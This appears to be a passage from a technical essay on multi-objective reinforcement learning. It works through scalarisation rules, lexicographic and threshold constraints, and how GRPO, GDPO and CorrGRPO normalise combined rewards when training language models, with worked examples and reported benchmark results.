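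Another experiment from 2024 found no advantage for non-linear rules. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models for 12 principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and combined their scores in several ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, the median and a product. Every combination beat a single overall preference model, but the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise.

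The two results are compatible. Williams asked GPT-4-Turbo which of two answers was better overall, and in such a judgement, too, a strength can make up for a weakness. Some of the principles were also fairly strongly correlated, and the rule for combining components matters less when they are correlated. One exception was sycophancy, where the weights fitted to human preferences favoured more sycophantic answers. A designer who wants less flattery would have to override that weight, whichever rule combines the scores.

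### Thresholds, priorities and the minimum

A threshold rule writes the constrained goal from earlier as a scalarisation function:

f(V1, V2) = V1 if V2 ≥ c, and V2 − M otherwise

where M is large enough that every policy below the threshold scores lower than every policy above it. No number of deliveries can then make up for care below c. But the rule treats care of 4.99 as a failure and 5 as a success, and gives no credit for anything beyond that. With c = 5, a policy worth (10, 5) beats one worth (9.9, 10).

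Lexicographic priority uses deliveries only to break ties in care. Since exact ties are rare, practical versions treat near-ties as ties. Rietz and colleagues permit an action only if its Q-value for the high-priority task is within ε of the best available, then choose among the permitted actions by the low-priority task. In the earlier example, driving fast has a Q-value of 0 for care and 10 for deliveries, driving slowly has 9 for each, and stopping has 10 for care and 0 for deliveries. With ε = 1, the robot may drive slowly or stop, and it drives slowly because that has the higher Q-value for deliveries. With ε = 0.5, it can only stop.

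They write this filter as a sum as well:

Q(s, a) = ln(c(s, a)) + Q1(s, a)

Here Q1 is the Q-value for deliveries, and c(s, a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. Therefore log c(s, a) is 0 or minus infinity, and no finite gain in Q1 can offset the penalty for a forbidden action. This is consistent with the theorem that lexicographic goals generally have no equivalent single reward, because the theorem concerns finite rewards.

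The slack applies separately at each step, so small losses can accumulate. A robot that gives up ε of care at every step can lose up to ε/(1 − γ) overall, which is 10 when ε is 1 and γ is 0.9.

Using the minimum of the components as the reward prevents a gain in one from offsetting a loss in the other, but this reward depends on the units as much as a sum does. Policy A scores 10 for deliveries and 4 for care, so its reward is 4. If the designer multiplies all care scores by three, A's care score becomes 12 and its reward becomes 10, the deliveries score. Small losses of care then no longer lower the reward.

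Safety researchers have used several of these rules. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a weighted penalty for side effects. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) instead give safety absolute priority in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and prove that their algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Rietz and colleagues object that such methods rely on constrained optimisation, and so still trade higher-priority tasks off against the lower-priority task during learning.

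### One step or the whole run

As with the minimum, it matters whether a transform acts on each step or on the whole run. Suppose the penalty is the square of the harm and, ignoring discounting, compare a run with ten scratches of size 1 to a run with one crash of size 10.

| Run | Sum of each step's squared harm | Square of the run's total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scratches | 10 | 100 |
| One crash | 100 | 100 |

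A designer who fears serious accidents should square the harm at each step, which penalises harm concentrated in one moment. One who fears gradual wear should square the total harm instead, which penalises a large total however it came about.

With the first method, the penalty for each scratch is always 1. With the second, the penalty is 1 for the first scratch and 100 − 81 = 19 for the tenth. Because this penalty depends on how much harm the robot has already done, the state must include a running total.

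If rewards are discounted, the agent needs to know the time step as well as the running total, as Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) show in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the robot must reach a discounted care total of 5, has 4 so far, and γ is 0.9. A quick route offers 1.2 more care and a slow one 2. At step 1, the quick route adds 0.9·1.2 = 1.08, which is enough. At step 5, from the same position and with the same running total, it adds only 0.71, so the robot has to take the slow route, which adds 1.18.

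*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) enforces a cost limit on individual runs by adding the accumulated cost to the state and penalising every run that exceeds the limit. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy never exceeds the limit. A finite penalty above a certain level guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit, but not that every run does.

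A remaining difficulty is that the agent needs a reward signal after training. Vamplew and Foale suggest predicting the rewards with a learned model instead, but warn against introducing that model only after training. In their two-step process, the model predicts the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent can't tell which component to balance, and its average minimum falls from 4 to 2. In an extended version, a safer first action would have led to (3, 3) every time. If the real signal won't be available later, the agent should train with the model from the start.

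These complications don't arise when all the reward comes at the end of a run, as it usually does for a language model's answer. No reward accumulates along the way, so the two methods are the same.

### Why non-linear rules are harder to learn

Even with the right state, MO Q-learning can go wrong under a non-linear rule, because each component's Q-value is an average over different futures.

Vamplew and colleagues illustrate the problem with three components and the rule f = 2·r1 − r2·r3. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes score 14 − 5 = 9. Another always gives (8, −3, −3), which scores 16 − 9 = 7. The first action is better on every run, but its stored Q-values are the averages, (7, −3, −3), which score 5, so the agent chooses the second. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference. They ran 100 trials for each setting,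 and all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the wrong action.

Interference can also occur when the environment involves no chance. Suppose the first action leads to a state where the agent can choose either of the two outcomes that score 9. An agent that breaks ties at random learns the average of the two, and again undervalues the action that led there. Always breaking ties the same way cut the share of trials that ended in a wrong choice by almost 30 percentage points, but some settings still failed in most or all of their trials. Vamplew and colleagues think the remaining failures occur because the agent's estimate of which action is best keeps changing while it learns. A weighted sum doesn't have the averaging problem, because any average of two outcomes with the same score also has that score.

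A second difficulty is that Q-learning often overestimates values. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but a non-linear rule may not. Vamplew and colleagues tested this on ten policies from a version of Deep Sea Treasure, adding the same error to every value. The weighted sum never chose wrongly. The threshold rule made many mistakes even when the error was tiny, and almost all its choices were wrong when the error was large. The Chebyshev rule fell between the two. In one case, an error of 2.5 made a policy that took 14 time units appear to meet the threshold rule's limit of 13, which moved it from eighth place to first.

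When the errors differed between policies, the weighted sum also made mistakes, though fewer than the other rules. But only four of the ten policies are optimal under at least one choice of weights, so the weighted sum also allowed the fewest trade-offs.

Random errors can also cause far larger losses under a threshold rule than under a weighted sum, where overestimating one action's score by ε loses the agent at most ε. In an example adapted slightly from Ding and colleagues, an action's score is its second component, minus 100 if its first component is 8.8 or less. An action worth (10, 5) scores 5, and one worth (8.5, 6) scores −94. If the agent overestimates the second action's first component by 0.5, it expects a score of 6, chooses that action and scores 99 points less than it would have with the first.

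Ding and colleagues studied these errors in Space Traders, a simulated two-leg trip in which the agent must travel as quickly as possible while succeeding on at least 88% of trips. The best policy is to fly out by the fast, risky route and return by the slower, safer one. MO Q-learning found it in only 1 of 20 runs. Gradually lowering the learning rate made the estimates steadier, but all 20 runs then settled on the same wrong policy, which takes the slow route out and the fast one back.

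This happens because the threshold applies to all trips, while the agent chooses using only what it knows at its current location. Failed outward flights never reach the second planet, so an agent that gets there has no record of the risk it took. The fast route home meets the 88% threshold on its own, so the agent takes it. The whole trip then meets the threshold only if the outward flight was slow.

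Giving a reward of −1 for each failure fixed this in all 20 runs, because the running total now reflected the risk of the outward flight. When Ding and colleagues added one more state between the risky choice and the failure, the agent went back to the wrong policy. They also tried an algorithm that keeps statistics on runs that never reach the current state. With a falling learning rate, it found the best policy for the original task in all 20 runs.

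## What is lost when rewards are summed before they are normalised?

A language model's rewards usually all come at the end of its answer, so it makes no difference whether they are added before or after discounting. But many training algorithms also compare an answer's total reward with the totals of other answers to the same question and rescale the difference. This step, known as normalisation, gives different results depending on whether the rewards are added before or after it.

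### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. The algorithm adds up each answer's component rewards to get its total, R.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from R.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

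The outcome is the answer's advantage:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The update then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, up to a limit on how far one update may move a token's probability.

Suppose a model writes four answers, with one reward for being correct and one for good format.

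| Answer | Correct | Well formatted | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |

Answers 2 and 3 succeed at different things, but both have an advantage of 0, so the update doesn't push the probability of either answer up or down. The standard deviations in this section divide by the number of answers minus one.

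Dividing each reward component by its own standard deviation before summing gives a different result from dividing the total by its standard deviation, because standard deviations don't generally add. Subtracting the mean gives the same result before or after summing, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

### Normalising each component first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose dividing first. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, subtracts each component's group mean, divides by that component's standard deviation, and only then adds:

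A = w1·(r1 − mean of r1)/σ1 + w2·(r2 − mean of r2)/σ2

Here σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group. A last step rescales the advantages of the whole training batch so that they don't grow as designers add rewards. In Liu and colleagues' tests, runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. The step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between the components.

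### Two different losses

Liu and colleagues correctly argue that GRPO maps different combinations of rewards to the same advantages. This happens for two separate reasons.

One source of loss is the division by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between totals. Suppose two groups each contain two answers, and each answer receives two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1 in the first group and 0 and 2 in the second, both groups end up with the same normalised values.

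| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Liu and colleagues think the second group should produce a stronger training signal, because its better answer earned both rewards. GRPO treats the two groups alike, but it would also do so with a single reward, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Totals of 0 and 100 would also give −0.71 and 0.71. Leaving out the division is enough to distinguish the two groups. Two earlier projects, Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, leave it out for a different reason, which is that the division biases training according to how hard each question is.

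The other reason is the addition, which gives many different reward vectors the same total. Answers 2 and 3 in the first table have the same total, so they have the same advantage with or without the division.

GDPO also gives those two answers the same advantage. Correctness and format have the same spread in that group, so a success on either one adds the same amount, and the advantages are 1.73, 0, 0 and −1.73.

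The same thing happens in an example that Liu and colleagues offer in GDPO's favour. Three answers have r1 = (1, 1, 0) and r2 = (0, 0, 1), so all the totals are 1 and GRPO's advantages are all 0. The paper says that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. But the normalised components are

r1: (0.58, 0.58, −1.15)

r2: (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15)

These are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero for every answer. Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation, but they would also make the plain totals differ, so GRPO could distinguish the answers too.

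### Separate normalisation changes the objective

GDPO does separate answers with equal totals when the components have different spreads. Suppose one of four answers earns the first reward and two others earn the second:

| Answer | r1 | r2 | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.37 |

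Answer 1 now ranks above answers 2 and 3. The reward it earned is rarer in this group and so has a smaller standard deviation (0.5 against 0.58), and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result.

In effect, GDPO still adds the raw rewards, but with weights of w1/σ1 and w2/σ2 that it recalculates for every group. GRPO divides the total by one positive number, which changes how strongly a question counts but not how the answers to it compare, so equal weights stay equal within each group.

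GDPO can greatly shift the balance between reward components. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are well formatted. The effective weights are 1.94 for correctness and 4 for format, so GDPO penalises a formatting mistake about twice as heavily as a wrong answer. If all 16 answers are well formatted, format no longer varies and has no influence.

For rewards of 0 or 1, we can work out what this amounts to. Let p1 and p2 be the model's chances of earning each reward on a question. In a large group, σ1 is close to √(p1·(1 − p1)), and likewise for σ2. If we ignore the limit on each update, GDPO with equal weights pushes the model towards a higher value of

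2·arcsin(√p1) + 2·arcsin(√p2)

because the slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p·(1 − p)). GRPO pushes towards a higher p1 + p2. The arcsine curve is steep at both ends, so GDPO values an extra percentage point about five times as much at 99% as at 50%. This differs from the concave transforms of the previous section, which give less and less credit to a component that is already high.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the case for GDPO to rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1. They train models to caption images, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and language quality. They prove that if the other answers in a group are fixed, an answer's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward, whereas its GDPO advantage also depends on how that total is divided among the components.

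The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the designer wants the extra distinctions. In the paper's illustration, two competing answers have rewards of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). A third answer with rewards of (1.0, 0.2) would get a GDPO advantage of 0.23, while one with rewards of (0.2, 1.0) would get 0.16. A designer who chose equal weights has said that these two versions of the third answer are equally good. GDPO gives the first a larger advantage only because of how the competing answers' rewards are spread.

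Ye and colleagues report that normalising rewards separately also produced better captions than GRPO. Their largest gains, though, are over the untrained models and come from the whole method, which also includes new rewards and a rule about length.

Unlike Q-decomposition, GDPO doesn't keep the reward components separate. It still gives each answer one number, and two answers in a group tie if they have the same reweighted total. Whether the new weights are better than the old ones is an empirical question.

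### Tool calling

In their most carefully repeated experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small language models to call software tools. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 according to how well the tool names and parameters match the right ones. They trained the models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four answers per question. The results below are scores on a public test of tool use, averaged over five training runs.

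| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.88% | 4.74% | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% | 40.87% | 82.23% |

(1.5B means 1.5 billion parameters.) GDPO improved on GRPO in both measures, but the gains are modest, especially for the larger model.

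Liu and colleagues measure the collapse by counting how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GRPO without the division can produce slightly more sets than ordinary GRPO, yet the model trained with it never learned the format (third row). The number of distinct sets is therefore a poor predictor of how well a method trains.

The rewards' different scales are a more likely explanation. A perfect tool call scores 6 points more than a completely wrong one, while good format is worth only 1 point. When all four answers to a question are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO's division enlarges that small difference to the usual size. Without the division, it stays small compared with the differences in correctness on other questions. GDPO goes further by putting format on the same scale as correctness on every question where both vary.

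### Mathematics

In the mathematics experiments, the two rewards have the same scale, with 1 for a correct answer and 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. The models trained for 500 steps on competition problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, one of the harder of the five tests, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | No training | GRPO | GDPO |
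|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beats GRPO in every row. Both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate than the untrained model's, though GDPO lost less accuracy. On the other four tests, training often raised accuracy as well as shortening answers.

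GDPO had fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons (five tests for each of three models). Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong for accuracy. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap of 2.3 points for the last model is less than one problem.

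The training curves show that, under both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

### Why smaller weights had little effect

A designer who cares more about correctness would lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7B model. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and the share sometimes fell when it was expected to rise. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

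They attribute this to the difference in difficulty. Writing a short answer is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learns to write short answers whatever the reward weights are.

Another reason small changes in the length weight have little effect under GRPO is that normalisation can cancel the weight. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. With a length weight of w, the totals are w, w, 0 and 0, which normalise to 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87 for any positive w. The weight cancels in every group where only length varies. GDPO applies its weights after this normalisation, so they don't cancel. But small changes in the weight had little effect under GDPO too, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

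### Rewarding length only when the answer is correct

The alternative is to give the length reward only to correct answers. A wrong answer then gets a total of 0 however short it is, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. This is no longer a weighted sum of the original rewards, because the reward for being short now depends on being correct.

| 7B model on AIME | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
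|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, and only GDPO with the condition beat the untrained model. Lowering the weight on length now also steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as expected.

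This experiment also helps test why GDPO works. With the conditional reward, each total comes from exactly one combination of components, so adding them loses no information. GDPO still scored 4.4 points higher than GRPO. Unless that gap is noise, it must come from the different weighting of components and questions, not from distinguishing combinations that have the same total.

Liu and colleagues used the conditional reward for programming as well. With two rewards, for passing tests and for length, GDPO's average pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's rate of over-long answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

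### When the rewards have very different spreads

The clearest later support for GDPO comes from *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model without any correct answers to check against. It rewards an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question, and for the model's confidence in each token. The agreement reward lies between 0 and 1, while the confidence reward varies much more.

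Two training runs of a 1.5B model differed only in whether the rewards were normalised before or after they were summed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% when the rewards were normalised separately and at 69.4% when they were summed first. After 280 steps, accuracy was 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively.

Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward influenced the model. The confidence reward's influence was 10 to 20 times as strong as the agreement reward's when the two were summed before normalisation, but similar when each was normalised separately. The imbalance matters because a model trained on the confidence reward alone soon learned to repeat a short template without ever giving an answer.

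This is good evidence that the weights were the cause, though each version had only one training run. But the comparison doesn't show that the weights need to change from group to group. Dividing the confidence reward by a fixed constant before adding might have worked as well, and neither this comparison nor the tool-calling experiment reports trying this simpler fix.

### When the rewards overlap

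Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found much less benefit from GDPO. They trained models to write code, using a reward with seven parts: 0.60 for passing all tests, 0.30 for resembling a reference program, 0.25 for running, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation. The table gives the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size | No training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
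|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO is level with GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points ahead for the largest.

CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' own method, starts from the formula for the variance of a sum. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on every component's variance and on the covariance of every pair. A component with a large scale can dominate that number. In their example with three rewards, one reward's variance accounts for 91% of it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

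A = (R − mean of R) / √(sum of all correlations)

The sum includes each pair in both orders, and each component's correlation with itself, which is 1. It leaves out any component that doesn't vary within the group.

CorrGRPO's numerator is the ordinary total, so answers with equal totals still tie. CorrGRPO also gives the same advantages to the two groups that Liu and colleagues use as their main example. With totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so the advantages are ±0.5/√1 = ±0.5. With totals of 0 and 2, both rewards vary and are perfectly correlated, so the advantages are ±1/√4 = ±0.5. CorrGRPO, the best method in this comparison, therefore has both of the losses that GDPO was meant to prevent.

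GDPO and CorrGRPO treat rewards that agree in opposite ways. If two normalised rewards have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is √(2 + 2ρ). This is 1.95 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.45 when ρ is −0.9, so GDPO produces advantages more than four times as large for a question on which the rewards agree as for one on which they conflict. Under GRPO, the advantages are the same size for both questions. CorrGRPO divides by a larger number when the rewards agree, so it doesn't count the agreement twice.

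Whether it is better to normalise rewards before or after summing them depends on why the rewards agree. Correct tool use and good format are separate achievements, so an answer with both may deserve stronger reinforcement. In the coding reward, however, a program that passes the tests must also have valid syntax, compile and run, so normalising these four checks separately can count one success four times.

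Separate normalisation also interferes with carefully chosen weights. If most programs compile, the compilation reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the rare failure a high effective weight, even though the designer gave compilation a weight of only 0.05. The weights must also be applied after the division, because multiplying a reward by 0.05 and then dividing it by its own standard deviation cancels the 0.05.

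Hu and colleagues compare CorrGRPO with GDPO only on coding, and the test split of their main dataset has 228 problems. On that split, GDPO's lead over GRPO with the 7B model (16.23% to 15.79%) amounts to one problem. CorrGRPO solved 18 more problems than GDPO, but that result comes from CorrGRPO's own developers. GDPO's results also come from its own developers.

### Four failed versions

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports the most negative results for normalising reward components separately. He trained an agent to answer questions by searching, with five components: overlap with the correct answer, support from the sources found, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. He tried four versions of a method that normalises each component separately, and none beat his earlier agent, which used a single combined reward.

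Verma distinguishes his method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, from NVIDIA's GDPO (Liu and colleagues), although both normalise each reward within the group before combining the rewards. The four versions failed in different ways. The first did not learn well, the second was unstable and crashed, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma gives no scores for the first two. The third failure was at least partly a hardware problem, so these runs are weaker evidence than four completed runs would be.

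His explanation is that the components were correlated, so that improving one made another look worse. This makes sense for answer quality and search cost, but it can't be right for rewards that rise together, since those reinforce each other when added. An agent that searches more tends to answer better but also incurs a higher search cost, so the quality reward and the cost penalty pull in opposite directions. Once both have the same spread, they partly cancel, as r1 = (1, 1, 0) and r2 = (0, 0, 1) did completely. A cost penalty meant to be small can then cancel much of the signal about whether the answer was right, which fits Verma's observation that the signal from correct answers became diluted.

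The earlier agent had two other advantages. It used a separate technique to keep the model from settling on one behaviour too early, and its reward already gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma thinks this condition already solved the problem that separate normalisation was meant to solve. Liu and colleagues' mathematics results partly support him. The condition helped under both methods, but GDPO still added to its benefit.
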